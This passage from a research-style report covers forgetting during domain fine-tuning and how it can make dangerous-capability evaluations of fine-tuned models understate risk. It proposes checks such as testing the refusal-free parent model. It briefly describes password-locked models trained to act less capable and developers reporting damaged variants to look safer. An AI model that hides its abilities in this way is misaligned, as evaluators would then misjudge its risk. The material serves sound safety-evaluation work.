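| GenQA, the worst public collection | 15.4 | 80.4 | 35.9 |
| Tulu V2 Mix | 16.6 | 82.7 | 37.5 |
| Evol-Instruct, the best public collection | 22.3 | 82.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama's requests, Llama's answers | 23.1 | 81.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama's requests, best of nine answers | 23.3 | 81.9 | 39.2 |

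Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose with seven of the eight public collections, but math scores fell with all eight. An evaluator who tracked only IFEval would have concluded that the public data worked. The main comparison has no model trained on medical data alone, so the public collections may have caused the loss in math or merely failed to prevent it. The tables report only general tests, so they don't show how much medicine the model learned from a mix that was less than one-fifth medical.

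### Why the studies disagree

The share of general data can't explain the disagreement by itself. One percent was enough for Bethune and colleagues, but 50 percent gave mixed results in CapTrack, and 83 percent did not preserve math skill when the data came from public collections.

The kind of data is a better explanation. Bethune and colleagues replayed text their models had already trained on, and Ding and Wang got their best results with requests generated by the model itself. Public instruction data comes from people or other models. Training a model to imitate it can override the model's confident predictions, just as training on domain examples can, so using more of it may make the problem worse. MiST seems to be an exception, because its general data was public. But Ovadia and colleagues measured instruction following and grade-school math, while the public collections in Ding and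 Wang's experiment most harmed performance on much harder math.

The studies also used different measures and training methods. CapTrack's 28 benchmarks can show one ability improving while another declines, as its mixed results do, but a single figure for error on web text cannot. Bethune and colleagues trained small pretrained models on plain text and stopped each run at its best domain score, whereas the other teams fine-tuned chat models on example answers.

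One experiment could separate these explanations. NVIDIA has published the pretraining and post-training data for Nemotron 3 Super. A researcher could train copies of the model on the same medical text and add the same amount of general data to each, using web text for one copy, public instructions for another, original post-training data for a third and the model's own answers for a fourth. Testing each copy on complete tasks with tools would show which kind of data protects agentic skill. Comparing them with a copy trained only on the medical text would show whether any of the added data did harm.

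### Rewriting the domain text

A developer can also reduce forgetting by changing the form of the domain material. *Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) taught Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct the contents of a set of news articles. One version of the model was trained on the articles themselves, then on 10,000 general instruction examples to restore its ability to converse. Another was trained on facts that a language model had extracted from each article, paraphrased several times and paired with simple requests, such as one for a fact about a certain company.

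The model learned more from the rewritten facts than from the raw articles, and it kept more of its general skill. Its accuracy on questions about the articles rose from 22.4 percent to 56.5 percent with the rewritten facts and to 45.0 percent with the raw articles. Its grade-school math score fell from 77.6 percent to 75.7 percent with the rewritten facts and to 65.5 percent with the raw articles. On MMLU-Pro, the harder knowledge test, its score rose from 33.6 percent to 35.3 percent with the rewritten facts but fell to 22.6 percent with the raw articles.

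Most of the math loss with raw text was therefore avoidable without giving up any domain learning. However, the general tests in this comparison don't involve tools, and the rewritten answers are single facts. An agent trained this way might stay good at arithmetic but still learn to stop too soon.

### Adapters and merged weights

Low-rank adapters and merging both keep the final model close to the original. Adapters limit how the weights can change during training, and a lower rank limits them more. Merging moves the weights back toward their original values after training.

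In CapTrack's experiments, both methods reduced forgetting but gave up some of the gains from domain training. Raising the adapter rank, raising the learning rate, or giving the trained model more weight in a merge improved legal performance but increased forgetting. Thede and colleagues also tried several merging methods on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and all of them had this trade-off, though it was steeper for some than for others. Applying preference training (DPO) after a merge recovered some of the lost legal performance while keeping part of the protection against forgetting.

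The size of the trade-off is hard to judge because only Llama learned much law from full SFT, gaining 9.6 percent on LegalBench. Qwen and Gemma gained so little that even a small reduction in their gains looks large in relative terms. The measure of forgetting is also an average over many abilities, so a setting that looks favorable could still damage tool use.

Merging worked better for the Qwen3 models trained on German medical text than for the theorem prover, but those studies differed in too many ways to show why.

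### Learning from an earlier version of the model

RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT, but a model can still lose skills during RL training. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. They saved 100 copies of the model during the run and tested them all on the same questions. There were 4,553 questions that at least three copies answered correctly, but the final copy answered only 2,808 correctly. The final copy therefore failed at least 1,745 questions that three or more earlier copies had solved.

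Some of that gap is luck. Suppose every copy has an independent 5 percent chance of answering a certain question. The chance that at least three of 100 copies get it right is then 88 percent, even though none can answer it reliably. Copies from one run resemble each other, so the real effect of luck is probably smaller, but it could still be large.

Bian and colleagues used on-policy distillation to recover lost answers. The model writes its own attempt, and a teacher model calculates its own probability for each possible next token at every point in that attempt. Training then moves the model's probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing the KL divergence between them. The model thus learns what to do in situations it actually gets into, such as after its own failed search. RL also uses the model's own attempts but gives only one reward per attempt.

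The teachers were copies of the model saved earlier in the same run. At regular intervals, the training program chose the copy that could solve most of the problems that the current model was failing. It trained only on the model's failed attempts at problems that the teacher solved more often. The loss covered the model's reasoning, tool calls and answers, but not the text that the tools returned.

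Average accuracy on seven sets of search questions rose from 35.6 to 38.4 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 38.8 to 46.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one. Scores also improved in the four other settings, which included online shopping and solving math problems with Python. These gains depended on filtering what the model learned from each teacher. On one question set, accuracy was 42.1 percent after RL, only 42.7 percent with the method but no filters, and 45.4 percent with the full method.

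The method itself still caused some forgetting. On Qwen3-4B, it recovered 60 of 2,000 validation questions but lost 45 others, a net gain of 15. The researchers also chose which version to examine by its score on those same questions, which tends to inflate the result.

In this setting too, a simple merge of saved copies from the run raised accuracy on the same question set from 42.1 to 43.7 percent without further training. The copies had all trained on the same task, so merging them didn't trade one skill for another.

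For domain training, the natural teacher would be the model as it was before that training. A developer could train a chat model on medical text, then have it answer ordinary requests while the original model corrected it token by token. This requires only the original weights, not private training data. Bian and colleagues didn't test this use, and their teachers had all practiced the target task. Another method in their comparison shows that the choice of teacher matters. It used the model itself as the teacher, with extra information about each problem, and the results stayed within about one point of the untrained model's average.

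### Adding records of agents at work

If replay protects only the skills it exercises, a developer who wants to keep agentic skill should include examples of it in the replay data. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, show that the quality of these examples matters a great deal. They trained Qwen3 models on 7,000 records of agents using tools, taken from one of four collections. Records in their own collection averaged 5.5 tool calls, and many calls depended on the results of earlier ones. Records in ToolLLM, an older collection, averaged 2.4 calls, most of them independent.

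Qwen3-8B-Base scored 37.0 percent on basic multi-turn tasks in BFCL after training on the new collection, the same as Alibaba's own chat version. It scored 0.5 percent after training on ToolLLM's records. Shi and colleagues attribute the low score partly to records that show agents calling tools but neglecting other parts of the conversation, such as summarizing what they found.

Poor records may also damage a model that already has the skill. When the researchers trained the chat version of Qwen3-14B on records from an NVIDIA collection, its score on the same BFCL tasks fell from 47.0 to 42.5 percent, while it stayed at 47.0 with their own records. The fall is about nine tasks out of 200, so it could be chance. They also report that the 8-billion-parameter chat model fell from 37.0 to 0.5 percent after training on ToolLLM records. That part of their table may contain a copying error, because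 the chat model's scores with the NVIDIA records match those of the model trained from Qwen3-8B-Base on all ten tests.

Training on agent records also has drawbacks. Qwen3-8B-Base lost accuracy on MMLU and on a test of common-sense knowledge with each of the four collections, though most collections improved its grade-school math. This is the reverse of the pattern in which a model gains knowledge and loses agentic skill, so combining agent records with a field's texts might balance the two losses. Shi and colleagues didn't train on such a combination.

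Jupiter-N is closer to that test. Its training set combined 30,000 terminal records with Welsh and cultural material, and the model improved at both Welsh and terminal work. To find unfamiliar tasks, Drayson had Nemotron begin a response to each task and kept the records where it was least certain about the next token. If overriding confident predictions causes forgetting, as Diao and colleagues argue, this selection might also have reduced forgetting. The report has no comparison with randomly chosen records, and an improvement of five terminal tasks out of 55 is too small to show whether it did.

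### How the methods compare

| Method | Skill protected | Cost in domain learning | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in 1 percent of the original pretraining text | Prediction of general web text | Almost none | Strong for small pretrained models, but says little about agentic skill |
| Mixing in public instruction data | Often instruction following, but not hard math | Grows with the share of general data | Mixed; the controlled test by Thede and colleagues found no systematic benefit |
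| Mixing in the model's own requests and answers | Math and instruction following | Unclear | Promising, but mainly from one 70-billion-parameter model |
| Rewriting domain text as requests and answers | Math and general knowledge | None; the model learned more | Moderate; the forgetting results cover one model and one set of articles |
| Low-rank adapters, or merging with the original | Average general ability | Some of the domain gain | Fairly strong for the trade-off, weak for its size |
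| On-policy distillation from earlier copies | Tasks the model solved earlier in the same training | None on average, though some answers are lost | Moderate for small agents; untested as a remedy after domain training |
| Adding records of agents at work | Tool use, if the records are good | Some factual knowledge | Strong that quality matters, weak for combinations with domain text |

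## What a fine-tuned model's score does and does not show about risk

When an evaluator trains a model to be dangerous and it still scores low, the natural conclusion is that it poses little danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes a common version of this reasoning in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025): a developer judges the risk to be low because the model lacks an ability that an attack would require. Wallace and colleagues likewise say that a poor score on their hacking exercises strongly suggests a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own, though a good score wouldn't prove that it is highly dangerous.

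*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that effective regulation requires evaluators to make their assumptions explicit. The inference from a low score has three premises:

- The evaluator trained the model as a capable attacker would.
- The trained model scored low on end-to-end tasks.
- The training did not damage the skills those tasks need.

If all three are true, the model's dangerous capability is probably low. Forgetting makes the premise about damage false. Let M now stand for the original model with only its refusals removed, M′ for the fine-tuned copy, and C for the highest success rate that an attacker with given resources could reach by any means. The attacker can always use M, so C is at least E(M). If training damaged the copy, then

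E(M′) < E(M) ≤ C

A low E(M′) therefore doesn't show that C is low, because fine-tuning may have damaged the copy that the evaluator tested. In the hacking experiment where poor training records damaged Qwen3-14B, for example, anyone who tested only the tuned copy would have missed nearly half of what the original could do.

Forgetting can also distort comparisons between models. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, and they expected most differences in setup to favor gpt-oss. If a rival still scored higher, they could be more confident that it was more capable. But a model damaged by fine-tuning may score below an untuned rival that the original would have beaten. This probably didn't happen on OpenAI's professional hacking challenges, where the original and tuned versions of gpt-oss scored about the same.

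### Reading too much into a knowledge score

Conversely, a higher knowledge score doesn't prove that a model is more dangerous in practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the capability levels at which the Forum's members would take extra precautions. Microsoft's lowest risk level covers models that can help people gather public information about threats, including by answering questions, but can't meaningfully plan or execute an attack. A model could therefore know a great deal about security and still be at that level.

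The knowledge score still matters. According to the Forum, companies' thresholds for cyber risk mostly concern models that carry out a whole attack by themselves and models that greatly help people with little expertise. A copy with more knowledge but a lower end-to-end score than its parent is less dangerous for autonomous attacks. It could be more dangerous when a person types the commands and asks it for advice, because the person supplies some of the skill that the model has lost.

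Even an adviser has to follow instructions and keep track of a conversation, though, and narrow training can weaken both abilities. A controlled trial would measure the effect on users more directly. Three groups of novices could attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, one using the tuned model, one using the original model, and one using only a search engine. If the group with the tuned model did best, the model's extra knowledge would have helped them more than any loss of skill hurt them.

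### Why the best version gives only a lower bound

An evaluator who has made several versions of a model must decide which score to report. METR (2024), in its guidelines for eliciting capabilities, says to use the version that performs best. This makes sense for a worst-case estimate, because an attacker could make and use any of those versions. If E₁, E₂ and so on are their true success rates, then

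max(E₁, E₂, …) ≤ C

The best version's score is a lower bound on what the attacker could achieve. Testing another version can raise this bound but never lower it. Including the original model with its refusals removed is therefore an easy way to guard against forgetting, because the bound can't fall below that model's score however badly the others do.

The true maximum may be much higher than the measured score. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute cites research in which better prompts, tools and similar techniques improved performance as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A post on the institute's work, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, notes that a pass rate alone can't show whether further engineering would let a model solve more tasks.

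The fine-tuned version with the best knowledge score may not have the best end-to-end score. METR allows evaluators to test only some of their versions if they can justify the choice, for example because those versions did best on a relevant benchmark. If that benchmark is a knowledge test, evaluators could select the version that lost the most general skill during fine-tuning.

Choosing the highest score also introduces an error in the other direction. Measured scores include luck, and the version that comes out on top is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Suppose every version has a 40 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks and tries each task once. The standard error of each score is

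√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) = 4.9 percentage points

If an evaluator tests three equally capable versions of a model, the highest score will average about 44 percent. With ten versions, it will average between 47 and 48 percent. Testing more versions therefore makes the highest-scoring one seem more dangerous.

The remedy is to choose the best version on one set of tasks and measure it again on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice about choosing prompts and settings in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It suggests using a few items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final measurement. It calls failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. A small collection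 of 40 hacking challenges, for example, would leave only 8 to 12 for the final measurement, which may be too few for a precise score.

Forgetting lowers the estimate and lucky selection raises it, and there's no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. The winner's score on new tasks doesn't have this upward bias, but it is still only a lower bound on C.

A confidence interval around a fine-tuned model's score accounts for chance in which tasks were sampled, but not for any damage fine-tuning did to the model's general skills. If a model fails five independent tasks drawn from a large collection, its true success rate on that collection could still be as high as 45 percent, using a one-sided 95 percent limit. If it fails 40, the limit falls to about 7 percent. Both limits apply only to the version tested. If fine-tuning damaged that version, testing it on more tasks would not show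 how well an undamaged version would do.

### Three versions of one model

The following scores are invented and given as percentages. An evaluator makes three versions of the same open-weight model. The first only has its refusals removed. The second is also trained on a large collection of security texts, and the third is trained on the same texts mixed with general data and records of agents at work. Each version gets one attempt at each of 200 hacking tasks and 200 general agentic tasks, such as repairing a spreadsheet or booking a trip.

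| Version | Knowledge test | End-to-end hacking | General agentic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed only | 62 | 30 | 70 |
| Tuned for knowledge | 78 | 18 | 45 |
| Tuned with mixed data | 75 | 36 | 68 |

The version with only its refusals removed provides the baseline, because an attacker can use it to get a success rate of about 30 percent at hacking without training the model on security. No result from the other versions can justify a lower estimate of what an attacker could achieve. This version scores 70 percent on the general test, which shows that it can usually follow instructions and operate tools. Many of its hacking failures may therefore come from a lack of security knowledge or from the difficulty of the tasks.

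The knowledge-tuned version fits the hypothesis. It gained 16 points on the knowledge test and lost 12 on the hacking test. The loss is about 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. This version also dropped 25 points on the general test, where the tasks are unrelated to security. That suggests it lost general skill rather than just learning bad hacking techniques. Its hacking score of 18 percent is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the original model could become, and its score of 78 percent on the knowledge test does not mean it is better at hacking.

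Suppose the evaluator had decided in advance that a model scoring below 25 percent at hacking would need no extra safeguards. If they had tested only the knowledge-tuned version, they would have decided the model needed none, even though an attacker could do better by skipping the security training.

The mixed-data version has the highest hacking score, so it gives the best available lower bound. Its general score is two points below the baseline, which could easily be chance, so there is no sign of serious damage. But its six-point lead at hacking is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, so the evaluator can't yet conclude that security training helped. If this version then solved 66 of 200 new tasks, the evaluator should report 33 percent instead of the original 36, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 26 to 40.

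These rows don't measure what two versions could do together. An agent running on the baseline model might consult the knowledge-tuned one whenever it needed a fact about security. That pair could outperform any of the three versions alone, and the evaluator would have to test it separately.

### Would attackers suffer the same loss?

An attacker who trains a model on security texts may damage it just as the evaluator did. If so, one could argue that the premise about damage is unnecessary, because the attacker's model will be just as impaired as the evaluator's. Research on safeguards offers some support for this argument. *A Few Steps Further* found that some attacks made a model more harmful but also reduced its general capability.

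The argument is right that a damaged model is less useful to an attacker, but it treats the damage from one training method as a limit on the model itself. Attackers who spoil a copy still have the original weights, so forgetting can take away the benefit of specialization but can't leave them worse off than if they had only removed the refusals. A capable attacker would also compare the copy with its parent and discard the worse one. An evaluator who keeps the worse one has not acted as a capable attacker would, so the premise about the attacker is also false.

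The attacker might also repair the damage with little extra training. The theorem prover relearned single tool calls from 100 examples, but recovered much less of its skill at multi-turn tasks. So malformed commands may be easy to fix, while an agent that loses track of a long task could take much more work.

Attackers may not need to restore the general skills a model lost in fine-tuning if they can have an untuned agent run the task and consult the fine-tuned model. A similar division of labor produced the theorem prover's training examples. The Frontier Model Forum warns that tests of single models can miss this danger. One model may be good at generating ideas but poor at implementing them, while another has the opposite strengths, so the pair could succeed where each would fail alone.

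In the earlier 30-step example, adding knowledge without losing reliability raised the success rate by about 11 points. A real general agent paired with a specialized model would probably gain less, because the agent has to recognize when it needs advice and notice when the advice is wrong. Google's drug-development agent, which could consult a specialized model, did only slightly better than the general model alone.

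Less skilled attackers may manage neither the repair nor the pairing. They would first have to notice that the model had lost a skill, which requires testing it before and after fine-tuning, a step many professional developers skip. They may also be unable to assemble good training data. Wallace and colleagues say that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. These attackers matter because the Frontier Model Forum reports that companies' cyber thresholds focus mainly on low-skilled attackers. The lost skill is a real barrier for someone who downloads a damaged security model and uses it as it is.

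That barrier may not last, because one skilled person could publish a repaired model for everyone else to download. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published refusal-free versions of many open-weight models. Removing refusals is easier than building a good hacking agent, so repaired specialist models may be slower to appear. Still, an evaluator can't assume that novices will have only the models they can make themselves.

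A loss of reliability also hinders some attacks more than others. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuned gpt-oss would need hundreds of attempts to solve most of the hardest challenges. They consider this feasible for a well-resourced attacker privately searching open-source code for flaws, but likely to deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. An unreliable agent could therefore be nearly as useful as a reliable one for the private search.

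Evaluators should therefore specify which attacker their estimate covers. The AI Security Institute distinguishes attackers by technical ability, knowledge of the field and computing resources. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* allows a test to limit the computing power or data available for fine-tuning instead of assuming unlimited resources. The relevant score for a novice may be that of the best downloadable model, while for a skilled attacker it is the best score from any version or combination. If the attacker can obtain a version of the original model without refusals, neither estimate should be lower than that version's score.

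### Checks that would reveal the problem

An evaluator can guard against these errors with four checks:

- Run the parent, with only its refusals removed, on the same end-to-end tasks as the tuned model, with the same tools, limits and number of attempts.
- Test both models on general agentic tasks from an unrelated field.
- Read the records of failed attempts by both models and classify the causes.
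- Report the uncertainty, the number of runs and every version tried.

Testing the parent model matters most because it directly shows whether ΔE is negative. The general test helps explain the result. If both the hacking and general scores fall, the training probably damaged general skill, but if only the hacking score falls, the security material itself may be the cause.

METR's 2024 guidelines come closest to asking for all four. They say a model should follow instructions, use the required formats and make appropriate use of its tools, and not be noticeably worse at these basics than previous generations. But comparing a model with an older generation can miss forgetting that a comparison with its own parent would reveal. In the invented example, if last year's model scored 40 percent on the general test, the knowledge-tuned version would pass with 45, despite having lost 25 points.

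METR also asks evaluators to explain every failed run and sort the failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures, such as refusals or simple formatting errors, have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, and "tradeoffs" have a fix that works on some tasks but may cause trouble on others. Evaluators should correct spurious failures or count those runs as successes, but they may leave real failures in the score after a good-faith attempt to remove them.

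This procedure would correct for some effects of forgetting. For example, a fine-tuned model that garbles its commands would get credit for tasks it could otherwise have solved. It would miss other effects, because METR's examples of real failures include forgetting the goal and struggling to use information from earlier in the task, and fine-tuning could cause both. The evaluator can tell whether these failures are limits of the original model only by checking whether it fails in the same way.

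If a model does much better on the development tasks than on the final ones, METR suggests also testing an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks, to see whether overfitting has lowered the final score. The untuned parent model is a natural choice for that test. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation when it published them.

In its protocol summary, the AI Security Institute calls for an appropriate baseline, a pilot study and fixing egregious failures. The baseline could be the model before fine-tuning, but the summary doesn't specify this. The techniques listed are prompts, tools, repeated sampling and arrangements of one or more agents, all of which leave the weights unchanged. That may be why the summary doesn't mention a test for skills lost in training.

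The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report recommends keeping versions of a model with fewer refusals for testing, possibly fine-tuned in the hazardous domain. It also advises evaluators to distinguish problems that are easy to fix from fundamental limits, and to interpret negative results from realistic simulations cautiously. It doesn't recommend checking whether the fine-tuning weakened general agentic skill. Following its advice to investigate unexpectedly low scores during a model's development could reveal a severe loss of skill, but only if the evaluator already knew roughly what score to expect.

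The International Network asks evaluators to classify failures and measure uncertainty. It warns that elicitation can lead them to misjudge a model, either by missing abilities it has or by overfitting to the test. Its document leaves agentic evaluations to other guidance, including METR's.

Reporting standards can help outsiders notice what an evaluator left out. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose one for tests of chemical and biological knowledge and skill. They ask developers to identify the exact versions tested, describe how they elicited each score, and report the mean, maximum, uncertainty and number of runs. They also ask for results under alternative conditions, which could include tests of the untuned parent model. They cite evidence that companies have tested many variants of a model to get a flattering score on ordinary benchmarks. In a safety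 test, a low score makes a model look safer, so a developer could mislead readers by reporting results only for a damaged variant.

| Guidance | Parent on the same tasks | General agentic skill before and after | Classified failures | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 guidelines | Not explicitly; asks for the best version | Partly; compares with earlier generations | Yes, for each failed run | Partly; flags large differences between runs |
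| AI Security Institute, summary of its protocol | Asks for a baseline but doesn't specify it | Not mentioned | Partly; asks for egregious failures to be fixed | Not mentioned |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 report | Not explicitly; asks for known reference points | Not mentioned | Yes, fixable or fundamental | Suggested |
| International Network, 2026 document | Not mentioned | Outside its scope | Yes | Yes |
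| McCaslin and colleagues | Could count as an alternative condition | Not mentioned | Not in its checklist | Yes |

Evaluators could also test whether their whole procedure would catch forgetting. METR suggests a similar check with a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. A good procedure should bring out the model's full ability without the password. To test for forgetting, evaluators could damage a copy of a capable agent by narrow training and give it to colleagues who don't know its history. If those colleagues report a score far below the original's and don't suspect a problem, the procedure could also underestimate a model whose full ability nobody knows.
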